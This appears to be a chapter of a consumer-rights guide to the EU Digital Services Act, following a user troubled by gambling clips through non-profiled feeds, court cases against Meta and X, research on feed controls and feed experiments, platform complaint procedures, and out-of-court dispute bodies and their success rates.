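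The ban on background profiling matters because a company can keep building a user's profile without using it to choose what the feed shows. Suppose Jonas spends October on the non-profiled feed and watches 40 betting clips. If the platform records them as signs of his interests, the personalised feed may show him even more betting when he returns to it. He cannot tell from the screen whether this is happening, but a data request might show whether the platform updated his inferred interests that month.

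### China's off switch

China has had a comparable rule since 1 March 2022, and it applies to recommendation services of any size. Article 17 of its provisions on algorithmic recommendation requires providers to offer either an option that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendations off. If a user switches them off, the provider must stop providing them immediately.

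The same article requires the option Douyin gives users to switch off interest tags one by one, which the DSA does not guarantee. Another article bans algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, which is close to what Jonas complains about. The DSA has no equally direct ban.

However, these rules also direct providers to promote "mainstream values" and to display approved material prominently, such as on home pages and in lists of popular searches. A user who turns off personalization gets a feed that depends less on their own behavior, but the state still influences what it contains.

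### Bits of Freedom v Meta

The fullest test of the EU rules so far comes from the Netherlands. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, and other organisations complained about Meta to the Irish regulator in April 2025 (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). Bits of Freedom also asked Meta directly to respect users' choice of a chronological feed. Meta refused and talks failed, so the group sued in Amsterdam that September, using a fast-track procedure for urgent cases because the Netherlands was due to elect a new parliament on 29 October.

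Facebook and Instagram already had chronological feeds, but users struggled to find and keep them. Someone who chose one would get the profiled feed back after closing the app, or even after moving between sections. CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* sets out what the court decided about each screen:

| Screen | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home and comments, iPhone app and website | Accessible | Users could switch directly |
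| Instagram home on Android, and Instagram Reels | Not accessible | The switch was behind a logo or label, or appeared only after swiping |
| Facebook home | Not accessible | Users had to go through a separate menu |
| Facebook comments | Accessible | Users could change "Most relevant" to "Latest" |
| Facebook Reels | Not accessible | There was no non-profiled option |

Meta's automatic return to the profiled feed was a more basic problem. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* quotes the court's reasoning that users take an active step to choose the non-profiled feed, so moving to another section cannot count as a decision to undo that choice. Making users choose "again and again" also causes "choice fatigue", meaning that they may eventually give up and accept the feed the company prefers. The court held that the automatic return breached Article 25 as well as the rules on access.

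On 2 October 2025 the court gave Meta two weeks to make the option easy to reach on the screens where it was not, and to keep each user's choice until the user changed it. The penalty for missing the deadline was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. The court refused to make Meta label its feeds "Profiled", add pop-ups or disclose more about its ranking parameters. It also dismissed the claims against Meta's US parent and its Dutch sales company, because Meta's Irish company provides the services in Europe.

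Meta had argued that any measures should end after the election, and also that the changes would take six to twelve months. Accepting both arguments would have meant that no user ever saw a change, and Fabbri took the combination as a sign that the company did not intend to comply. This is not proof of bad faith, because lawyers often put forward fallback arguments that conflict with each other.

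Meta appealed and asked for the order to be suspended until 31 January 2026. On 28 October, the day before the election that had made the case urgent, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2025:2886* (2025) suspended it until 31 December, so the vote took place with the old design. The judges accepted that the changes affected core systems and needed testing and approval from Apple and Google. They thought a temporary fix would save little time and carry much greater risks. They chose the earlier date because Meta had said it needed three months, which they counted from the original ruling.

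Meta reported that it had made the changes on 6 January 2026, far sooner than the six to twelve months it had first estimated. Dutch users could now choose a chronological feed of the accounts they followed and keep it after closing the app. About 4% of users had to wait until mid-March, which Meta attributed to bugs and other technical problems.

One working day before the appeal hearing in January, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, according to Bits of Freedom's *Where do we stand in our legal fight* (2026). It still disagreed with the finding and planned to contest it in full proceedings instead. The appeal judges then mainly had to decide whether the case had been urgent enough for the fast-track procedure and how large the penalties should be.

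On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) ruled that the claims were urgent by nature, with or without an election, because they sought to stop an ongoing violation and protect people's freedom to gather information. It noted that 4% was a small share of users but still a large number of people, and it refused to give Meta more time. It also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new limit after 100 days instead of 50, and any further delay would cost it nothing more.

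The group lost on several other points. It argued that Instagram users would not realize the small "v" beside "For You" led to another feed, but the judges accepted Meta's explanation that it is a common symbol for a drop-down menu. They did not consider whether the non-profiled feed lacked essential functions, because the group had not based a claim on that concern. This gap is important because a feed can be easy to select but unpleasant enough that people switch back to the profiled one. The court also refused to bring Meta's US and Dutch companies into the appeal.

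Bits of Freedom spent months checking whether Meta had complied. In the organization's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), Rejo Zenger explains that Meta often shows different groups of users different versions of a screen to see which works best. When testers could not find the switch, they did not know whether they were in one of these groups, had run into a bug or had found a violation. By August, Bits of Freedom had concluded that Meta seemed to be complying with all the orders, but the two were still discussing whether Meta had done so on time.

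A single user would find this even harder. If Jonas's choice keeps disappearing, he should record his screen as he selects the feed, closes the app and reopens it, and note the date, device and app version. Otherwise the company can reply that the control works for everyone else.

Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reassess the facts. If Meta wins, it may be able to bring back the old design. The orders cover only the Netherlands, so Meta does not have to follow them for users in Belgium or Germany, although the same articles of the DSA apply there. The European Commission could settle the matter for the whole EU, but Fabbri notes that the Commission has not officially said what Article 27(3) requires of an interface.

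### YouTube's blank page

YouTube does not have a separate switch for a non-profiled feed. EDRi tested the website and the Android app in February 2026 and found that users had to turn off their watch history instead. This took at least five steps on the website and seven in the app, and none of the screens mentioned a non-profiled option. YouTube warned users that turning history off might limit personalised features in other Google services, so they had to accept that risk to get the feed the DSA requires.

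Afterwards the home page was blank except for a prompt to turn history back on, which took two clicks. Recommendations still appeared next to any video the user played. EDRi presumed that these did not depend on profiling but did not test this.

EDRi complained to the Belgian regulator in March 2026 and asked it to refer the case to the European Commission. EDRi argued that the steps breach Article 27(3), that the permanent prompt breaches Article 25, and that the empty home page breaches Article 38 because it offers no recommendations without profiling. YouTube could instead fill the page with the videos most watched in the past hour or day. EDRi pointed to LinkedIn, which lets users choose between "Most relevant first" and "Most recent first" at the top of the feed.

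EDRi has a strong argument about the hidden setting because the Amsterdam court objected to a much shorter detour on Facebook. The case against the blank page is less clear. Google could argue that a page without recommendations has no recommender system that needs an alternative. Jonas might prefer an empty page, because he would have to decide what to watch before seeing a suggestion. But an empty page doesn't help someone who wants to discover new videos without being profiled, and Article 38 requires an option for each recommender system.

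### Whether the controls change the feed

Smaller controls, such as the "Not interested" button, leave profiling on. They give the system more information about the user, which it may use to show less of similar content.

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a Mozilla Foundation study, is the best-known test of such controls. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to YouTube videos. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer's button to send YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for a control group, nothing. They then used a language model trained on human judgements to count how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

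Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, disliking it 12%, and pressing "Not interested" 11%. YouTube replied that its controls do not block whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. That concern is reasonable for political news, but less so for gambling.

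A later study found a much larger effect. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic and then try to remove that topic from their recommendations. Using "Not interested" on the home page removed an average of 88% of the recommendations on that topic. It had little effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

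The two results are less contradictory than they look. Liu and colleagues' accounts pressed the button repeatedly and did little else, while Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally and could keep watching similar videos. Liu and colleagues also counted videos on a topic, whereas Mozilla counted videos similar to a rejected one. A determined user can probably clear a topic from the home page, but few people will press the button as consistently as a program. The rebound that Kaplan and colleagues measured on TikTok also suggests that consistency matters.

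TikTok and Instagram also let users reset their recommendations. There is less public evidence on resets, but the European Commission's investigators found that the effect on TikTok was short-lived, as one would expect if the ranking still rewards the same behavior. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated accounts on TikTok and reported that the app identified many of their interests in less than two hours, mainly from how long they lingered on videos. If Jonas resets his feed and then watches the first few betting clips to the end, his old recommendations may return within an evening or two.

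Few published figures show how many people use any of these controls. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the US and found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Of those who did, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, which is just under half of everyone surveyed, although people may misremember what they have pressed. Platforms could work out from their own records how often people switch to a non-profiled feed. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research into this question, among others.

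More people might use the controls if they offered something between full personalisation and none. Reviglio and Fabbri suggest letting users set the percentage of their feed that is personalised. In the doctoral thesis *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (2026), Fabbri tested controls on a purpose-built short-video platform, where users could adjust topics and variety with sliders. With a topic slider, Jonas could set gambling to zero and keep the recommendations he likes, such as cooking clips.

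### Whether a different feed changes the person

Jonas may keep betting even if the betting clips disappear. Randomised experiments can test whether changing a feed affects its users, but most have studied politics, so they are a limited guide to gambling.

The largest test of a chronological feed took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues worked with Meta to randomly assign consenting users to their usual feed or a chronological one for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). The analysis covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

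The chronological feed clearly reduced the time people spent in the apps. On Facebook, participants who kept the usual feed spent 73% more time per day than the average US user, while those on the chronological feed spent 37% more. This means that the change cut their time by about a fifth:

1 − 1.37/1.73 ≈ 21%

On Instagram the figures were 107% and 84%, a cut of about 11% in time spent. If the Facebook result applied to Jonas, his 95 minutes a day would fall to about 75. But he watches short videos, and he might spend the extra time on other apps. Participants on Instagram's chronological feed used TikTok and YouTube more.

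On Facebook, people on the chronological feed also saw less uncivil content, but about two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation, knowledge or other key attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its usual feed during the experiment, which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in it. Someone who switches feeds in an ordinary month may therefore see different results.

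Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a different method and got a different result on attitudes in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their browser extension, which worked without X's cooperation, used a language model to identify posts expressing hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved those posts up or down. The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 US election campaign and included 1,256 people.

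When the extension moved hostile posts down, people felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. When it moved them up, people felt colder by a similar amount. Two points is a small change for one person, but it appeared within days. The result suggests that the posts matter more than whether the feed is chronological. The Facebook experiment changed many things at once, some of which might have cancelled each other out, while Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of one kind of post. If the same is true of gambling, a filter for betting clips could help Jonas more than a chronological feed.

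*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 555,800 customers on one of Alibaba's shopping platforms in China. For a random group, the home page stopped using personal data to recommend products, much as if they had turned personalisation off. These customers clicked on and bought considerably less. Personalised recommendations can therefore affect how much people spend, at least when they can buy the recommended product on the same platform. The connection is less direct for Jonas, who bets in a different app.

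*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large experiment on X, which randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. About three-quarters were already using the algorithmic feed. The assignment therefore switched the algorithm on for some participants, switched it off for others, and left the rest with the feed they had.

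Switching the algorithm on made people more active on X and moved some of their political opinions in a conservative direction. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as crime, inflation and immigration, which Republicans tend to emphasise. Their party allegiance and their hostility towards the other side did not change significantly. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions.

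The researchers traced part of this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed people more posts from conservative activists, and some began following those activists. The chronological feed draws its posts from the accounts a person follows, so the activists' posts still appeared when these people returned to it.

The asymmetry may have other causes, because the experiment randomized who switched feeds but not which feed people started with. Those who had already chosen the chronological feed may have been easier to influence, or may have had less previous exposure to the algorithm's selections. The experiment also covers only one platform in one period, and X has changed its ranking system since then.

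Still, Jonas can act on the finding about followed accounts. If he started following three tipsters because the personalised feed kept showing them to him, a chronological feed will still show him every clip they post. When he switches, he should unfollow them and unsubscribe from any betting channels he joined. His habit of opening the betting app on Saturdays may also outlast the feed that encouraged it, so he could set a deposit limit with the bookmaker without waiting to see whether the new feed helps.

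## Complaining to the platform

If Jonas still sees betting clips after changing his feed, he may want to complain to the platform. The DSA requires platforms to run a free complaints procedure with human review. However, most of it is open only to people who have posted something or reported something illegal, and Jonas has done neither.

### The four steps

| Step | Who can use it | What the platform must do |
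|---|---|---|
| Contact point (Article 12) | Any user | Offer a quick electronic way to reach it that does not rely only on automated tools |
| Notice (Article 16) | Anyone who believes an item is illegal | Confirm receipt, decide, and tell the person the outcome |
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | A user whose content or account the platform restricts, without having to ask | Explain the restriction and how to challenge it |
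| Internal complaint (Article 20) | A user whose content or account the platform restricted, or a person whose notice it rejected | Review the decision, not solely by automated means |

Jonas can write to the company's contact point, which Article 12 guarantees him, but the article does not oblige anyone there to investigate his feed. If he wants an answer by a particular date, he should submit his question as a data request, which has a one-month deadline.

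A statement of reasons must specify what the platform restricted and for how long, the facts it relied on, whether software detected the content or made the decision, which law or rule the content broke, and how the user can challenge the decision. Platforms don't have to send one for deceptive bulk advertising such as spam.

The user then has at least six months to complain. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and it must send reasons either way. Software may sort the complaints and suggest outcomes, but qualified staff must supervise the decisions. This review is easier to get than review under Article 22 of the GDPR because the user does not have to show that the decision affected them significantly. However, the DSA sets no fixed deadline for the answer, and micro and small enterprises are exempt from Article 20.

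The six-month period for complaining starts on the day the platform informs the user of its decision. If the user never receives a statement, the period does not start, but they may never find out that there is anything to complain about.

### Why a viewer has nothing to appeal

If a woman posts clips of herself celebrating winning bets and the platform demotes them for breaking its gambling rules, she gets a statement of reasons and can complain. Jonas, who only watches the clips, gets no statement and can't complain, because the platform hasn't made a decision about any content of his.

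The woman's rights also have a gap. Article 17 covers only restrictions that a platform imposes because content is illegal or breaks its terms. If the platform shows her clips to fewer people because its ranking model predicts that fewer will finish them, it owes her no explanation, even though she would see the same fall in views as she would under a restriction.

The procedure is designed to protect people from platforms that limit what they can say by removing or hiding their posts without good cause. A platform could still accept a viewer's complaint about a whole month of clips, but the DSA does not require it to.

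### Reporting an illegal advert

Jonas can obtain a decision to appeal by reporting something illegal. Many countries require bookmakers to hold a national licence, and one of the adverts in his feed may come from a company without one. His notice must explain why the advert is illegal, give its exact location and include his name and email address. He must also confirm that he believes the report to be accurate. He could write:

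"This advert promotes a bookmaker that is not on our gambling regulator's list of licensed operators. I saw it on 2 December at 21:14. Here is the link."

He should save the link and a screenshot straight away, since he may not see the advert again. If the platform leaves the advert up, it must tell him and explain how to challenge the decision. He then has six months to file an internal complaint. If the platform replied that the bookmaker has a licence from another country, for instance, he could point to the national rule that requires a local one.

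A successful complaint would remove only one advert, and at least on Meta's platforms, there are far too many scam adverts for individual reports to deal with. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, published on 3 December 2026, describes millions of scam adverts that users in the EU had seen billions of times.

Most of what Jonas objects to is probably legal, so a platform would be right to reject a notice about it. He should not report legal clips as illegal in the hope that a human will look at his feed. After a warning, platforms must suspend the handling of notices from people who frequently send obviously unfounded ones.

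He could instead report clips that break the platform's own rules on gambling. It is less certain that he could appeal if the platform disagreed. Article 20 covers decisions "whether or not" to remove content that breaks a platform's terms, which favours him, but platforms have not always offered an appeal in this situation. In November 2025 Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, opened a formal investigation into X's complaints system, partly because it was concerned that users might be unable to appeal when X refused to remove posts they had reported under its rules. It also set out to check whether X properly told people the outcome of their reports, and whether the system was easy to find and use.

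### Mekić v X

Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher with more than 20,000 followers on X, has tested more of this procedure than almost anyone. On 11 October 2023 he posted about criticism of a proposed EU law under which companies would scan private chats for child sexual abuse material. X's detection software flagged the Dutch word for child pornography in his post and restricted his account.

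X did not tell him. He heard from other users that they couldn't find him, as he later told Leiden University (2025). His name had disappeared from search suggestions and his posts from search results, and people who did not follow him no longer saw his posts in their timelines.

On 13 October he emailed X to ask what had happened and requested his personal data. Two days later he received a standard reply saying that a specialist would review his request and "may get back to you in select cases". The next day, X reviewed the restriction, found it unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him. In November it answered his data request by referring him to parts of its privacy policy.

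X also claimed to have emailed Mekić that month about how its software can restrict posts, but he disputed receiving the email. In it, X mentioned safeguards for journalists and researchers, which had evidently not worked for him, but did not confirm that it had restricted his account. X's lawyers identified the post in January 2024, three months after his first message, when two court cases were under way.

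He could easily have blamed the wrong post for the restriction. On 13 October, the day he learned of it, a newspaper had published his article criticising the European Commission. He had shared that article on X, but the post that triggered the software was two days older.

Mekić represented himself in both cases. In the first, brought under the GDPR, X argued that the decision was not solely automated because people had set the software's parameters. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) rejected this argument on 4 July. It held that a human is involved only when someone with the authority to change the restriction assesses it using all the relevant information. It found the effect on Mekić significant because he used the account for his work and because being linked to child abuse could have had serious consequences for him. X should therefore have told him about the restriction when it imposed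 it, so that he could object.

The court gave X one month to hand over Mekić's data and explain the decision, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day it was late. The order covered his entries in Guano, X's internal log of actions taken on an account, and any "reputation scores" and labels. X had denied using these scores, but Mekić produced screenshots showing labels on accounts. He had no comparable evidence that X had put him on a blacklist, and the court refused that part of his request.

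He brought the second case under the European Small Claims Procedure, a simplified route for cross-border claims of up to €5,000. X objected that complying would cost it far more than that. On 5 July, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) ruled that only the value of his own claim counted toward the limit. Otherwise, a large company could escape the procedure because a ruling might affect its other users.

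X argued that Article 17 of the DSA did not apply because it had restricted an account, not specific content. The judge answered that hiding the whole account also hides the posts in it. None of X's messages contained everything the article requires. Even the lawyers' letter did not explain how Mekić could challenge the restriction. X also cited the enormous number of posts it handles, but the judge noted that the DSA requires more of large platforms.

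The ruling on the contact point may help more people. Mekić described getting a message from one automated form that there was no restriction, and an error from another when he tried to object to a shadowban. The court held that an email address with a standard reply did not satisfy Article 12. It ordered X to give him a working contact point within two weeks or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000.

The judge found that X had breached Article 17 but refused to make a formal declaration or order a new statement of reasons, because Mekić by then knew why X had restricted him. This weakens platforms' incentive to explain restrictions promptly, since a company can ignore a user for months and still avoid an order by explaining itself once he sues.

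Mekić also received $1.87, the share of his subscription fee for the days his account was hard to find. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) described this as the first award of damages under the DSA, but the court awarded it for breach of contract. It had ruled that the terms letting X withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason were unfair. The award therefore does not show what a user with a free account could claim.

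The dispute over his data was still in court two and a half years after the five-day restriction. In August 2024 X offered him some of the data if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*. He refused, and a court upheld the daily penalties. X later released his Guano entries with large parts blacked out. In April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the originals and rejected most of X's claims of secrecy, as ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reported. The court let X withhold employees' names, and also the exact times of automated actions, because those times might help people who run bots.

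The Dutch government played down the wider effect of the appeal ruling, telling members of parliament that the ruling applied existing law to one set of facts (Van Bruggen, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet*). But the state secretary accepted that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances. Jonas could cite the ruling if the platform redacted the labels it had attached to his account.

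Jonas's complaint would be much harder to prove than Mekić's. Leerssen points out that anyone can check whether an account has vanished from search by typing in its name. When a platform demotes a post in people's feeds, the user has to show where it would otherwise have ranked. Jonas would have to show what his entire feed would have looked like, which he can't find out by searching.

### How often appeals succeed

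Most people who complain do not go to court. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems in the DSA's first two years. Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* reported an earlier Commission figure of 35%.

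These reversals matter to the people who got their posts or accounts back. But the percentage does not measure how accurate platforms are, because it covers only the decisions that people chose to contest. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. Thirty of the people it wronged appeal, along with 30 whose posts did break the rules. Reviewers recognise 18 of the mistakes and reject every other appeal:

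18 / 60 = 30%

The platform made 100 mistakes, an error rate of 10%, and 82 of them are still in place. If reviewers became careless and rejected every appeal, the reversal rate would fall to zero and the platform would appear to make no mistakes. The reversal rate would probably rise if the appeal button were harder to find, since people with weak cases might be the first to give up.

Users contest a small share of moderation decisions. Even at 17 million decisions a day, the low end of the reported range, platforms would have made more than 12 billion in two years, so users contested little more than 1%. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their decisions to enforce their own terms, not in response to reports of illegal content, so a reversal usually means that a company has changed its mind about how its own rules apply.

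Platforms are easier to compare now because, since July 2025, they have had to use a common format to collect figures such as the number of complaints, the median time to decide them and the number of decisions reversed. The first reports in this format were due in early 2026. Differences in reversal rates can still mislead, because platforms moderate different things.

Two platforms with equally good reviewers can have very different overall reversal rates if their users appeal different kinds of decisions. Suppose both platforms reverse 10% of contested spam decisions and 50% of contested nudity decisions. If nine in ten appeals on the first platform concern spam and the rest concern nudity, its overall reversal rate is 14%. If those proportions are swapped on the second, its rate is 46%. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that the second platform makes far more mistakes or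 treats its users more generously.

A user may remain dissatisfied even after a platform reverses its decision. X corrected its mistake about Mekić within five days, which is a good response time, but he still did not know what had happened or whether it would happen again. A post about the news may also be worthless by the time the platform restores it.

In 2019 Shagun Jhaver and colleagues published a survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts moderators had just removed. More than a third did not understand why. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair, although moderators may have explained the clearest cases more often. The survey supports the idea behind the statement of reasons, but it covered removals, not appeals.

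In an online experiment published in 2020, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several ways of contesting an unfavourable moderation decision. None made participants see the decision as fairer or feel more in control than having no appeal at all. This suggests that adding an appeal button will not by itself restore trust. It is not a reason to abolish appeals, which can correct mistakes even when people dislike the process.

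### Appeals without an explanation

Until recently, many users of Facebook and Instagram could do little more than press such a button. The European Commission provisionally found that Meta did not let people challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The appeal systems did not appear to let users explain why they disagreed or attach evidence, according to PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act*. Someone in Mekić's position could not have pointed out that the suspicious word came from a news headline.

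The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act* reports that Meta denied breaking the law. Meta later offered changes. The European Commission made them binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry them out, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

Users will be able to give their reasons in a text box and attach up to three files. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reported that people will reach the form for reporting illegal content within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. They will be able to choose a common category, such as fraud, instead of writing a legal explanation. Meta must also remove prompts that urged people to consult a lawyer before reporting.

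These improvements would help anyone reporting an illegal betting advert on Instagram. However, Ströbele Romero (2026) called them superficial in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* and pointed to unsolved problems such as unjustified account suspensions. A text box helps only if a reviewer reads what the user wrote and has time to check it, and the Commission can verify the number of clicks much more easily than it can verify that.

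It also matters what the reviewer has the power to change. Vaccaro and her colleagues read the appeals their participants had written and found objections to the use of automation, to inconsistent enforcement and to the purpose of the moderation itself, as well as to the decision. A reviewer who can only restore or remove a post cannot address these wider objections. If Jonas used the text box to complain about his feed, the reviewer could take down the unlicensed bookmaker's advert but could not change how often the platform shows him betting content.

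## Independent review outside the courts

If the platform rejects Jonas's report about the unlicensed bookmaker's advert, he can go to a dispute settlement body, a certified independent organisation that reviews moderation decisions under Article 21 of the DSA. The review is free for him, but the platform can ignore the result, and he cannot use the review to complain about his feed as a whole.

### Who can apply and who pays

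National Digital Services Coordinators certify out-of-court dispute bodies for up to five years and can withdraw the certificate. According to the European Commission, a body must be independent of platforms and users, have relevant expertise, and not tie its members' pay to the outcome of disputes. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) counted eleven bodies in September 2026. Users can choose any body that covers their platform, language and type of dispute, even one in another EU country.

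People can apply if a platform restricted their content or account, or rejected their report about someone else's. They do not have to complain to the platform first. The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in highly complex cases, according to Freshfields' *DSA decoded #8* (2025). The platform must cooperate in good faith, but the decision does not bind it, and the user can still go to court. Lawmakers rejected binding decisions because experts and policymakers feared that such decisions would hand the work of judges to private organisations.

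The platform pays the body's fee whether it wins or loses. The DSA also lets bodies charge users a small fee, which the platform refunds if the user wins, but no body currently charges one. The Irish body, Appeals Centre Europe, announced a €5 fee but never charged it. Hungary's body charged about €10 until its regulator cut the fee to zero in March 2026. Users can choose between bodies, so one that charged them would lose users to the others.

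Sullivan and colleagues argue that this arrangement encourages quantity over quality. They are from the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, which represents platforms in talks with the bodies, and platforms would save money if fewer people applied. But their point about the evidence behind Article 21 is fair. In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a similar system in a laboratory game and found that it made a platform's decisions more accurate. In their game, complainants paid a noticeable fee that they got back only if they won, and the result bound the platform. Article 21 in its current form has neither feature, so the experiment cannot show that Article 21 improves moderation.

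### One dispute from form to outcome

In December 2025 a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes disputed Facebook's removal of a picture. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* describes the case and the steps every dispute follows.

The user creates an account on the review body's website and fills in a short form. Staff check that they can handle the dispute and ask the platform for the content, which it has 30 days to supply. Reviewers then compare the content with the platform's own rules, including any exceptions it makes on human rights grounds. In one case, Meta had removed a picture in which the photographer had blurred both nipples, as Meta's rules require, so the reviewers overturned the removal. They recommended that Meta restore the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026.

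Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to issue a decision. Much of that time can be spent waiting for the platform. A Romanian user disputed the suspension of a TikTok account in March 2025, but TikTok did not send the post in question until May. The reviewers found that the post did not break the hate speech rules, and TikTok followed their recommendation to restore it and remove the strike against the account.

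Both users got a review of the merits because the platform supplied the content. If a platform does not, the body can issue a default decision, which is a ruling for the user without such a review. If Meta had never sent the photograph, the photographer could have won by default without getting the picture restored, and the decision would have given Meta no reasons to reconsider the removal.

### What the success rates mean

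Appeals Centre Europe received just over 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. About 12,400 were eligible, meaning that they fell within its scope and included enough information. By the end of March it had made 10,285 decisions. It overturned the platform after review in 1,714 cases, upheld the platform in 1,193, and issued default decisions in the other 7,378. These numbers produce very different success rates:

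| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users who won, out of cases reviewed | 1,714 / 2,907 | 59% |
| Users who won after review or by default, out of all decisions | 9,092 / 10,285 | 88% |
| Users who won after review, out of eligible disputes | 1,714 / 12,400 | 14% |
| Users who won after review, out of all disputes received | 1,714 / 24,000 | 7% |

The 59% figure is how often users win when reviewers have seen the content. Like the reversal rate for internal complaints, it does not measure how often moderation decisions in general are wrong. The 88% figure is higher, but in most of those wins nobody examined whether the platform was right.

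The most discouraging figure for someone about to fill in the form is that only about 7% of disputes led to a ruling on the merits in the user's favour. The rate is approximate because some disputes were still waiting for a decision and some decisions concerned disputes from before April 2025. It also counts people who came with problems the body does not handle, such as hacked accounts. None of the four rates measures how many users got their post or account back, because platforms do not consistently tell the body what they did.

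Even the 59% depends heavily on who complains. Three campaign groups against hate speech, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes and won 68% of them. Taking 1,000 as the number, the success rate for everyone else was:

(1,714 − 680) / (2,907 − 1,000) ≈ 54%

The overturn rate also varies by type of dispute. Reviewers overturned 63% of decisions to leave reported content up, 52% of decisions to remove content, and 35% of account suspensions. The suspension figure comes from fewer than 150 cases, although users submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions.

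### What platforms do with the decisions

User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin, has published results that look better for users. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that in 2025 User Rights found the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. This figure is probably more comparable to Appeals Centre Europe's 88% than to its 59%, because User Rights also rules for users when a platform supplies too little information. In cases where it needed the platform to send restricted content, it decided 66% on the basis of missing information, and users won nearly all of those. In cases with a substantive legal review, it disagreed with the platform 72.1% of the time.

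User Rights also tracks what happens to the content afterwards. TikTok's handling matched its recommendations in almost 90% of cases and Meta's in about 13%, but these figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. When Eder and colleagues count only cases in which the platform acted on a ruling for the user, the rates are 69% for TikTok, 53% for LinkedIn and below 7% for Meta.

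Some of these users won without a ruling. User Rights first sends the complaint to the platform and asks it to reconsider, and platforms corrected their decision at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. An early correction is probably the best outcome for most users, since they get their post back without waiting for a decision that the platform could ignore.

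TikTok's good record with User Rights does not extend to every kind of dispute. Appeals Centre Europe sent Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube more than 1,000 decisions on the three campaign groups' disputes, and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. Platforms may be more willing to restore a user's own post than to take down somebody else's. If so, Jonas would be in the weaker position, because he could only ask for a removal.

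### Why platforms do not supply the content

Most default decisions concern suspended accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. According to Appeals Centre Europe, platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find the content, even when the user has provided all the details the platforms agreed to work with. At other times they send only the short biography from the user's profile.

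Platforms often argue that they do not have to take part. Article 21 covers decisions made because the information a user provided was illegal or against the platform's terms. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a position paper by ten of the bodies, quotes letters in which platforms refuse to engage because they had acted on the user's behavior, not on content. In one case, the platform had disabled an account for allegedly impersonating someone.

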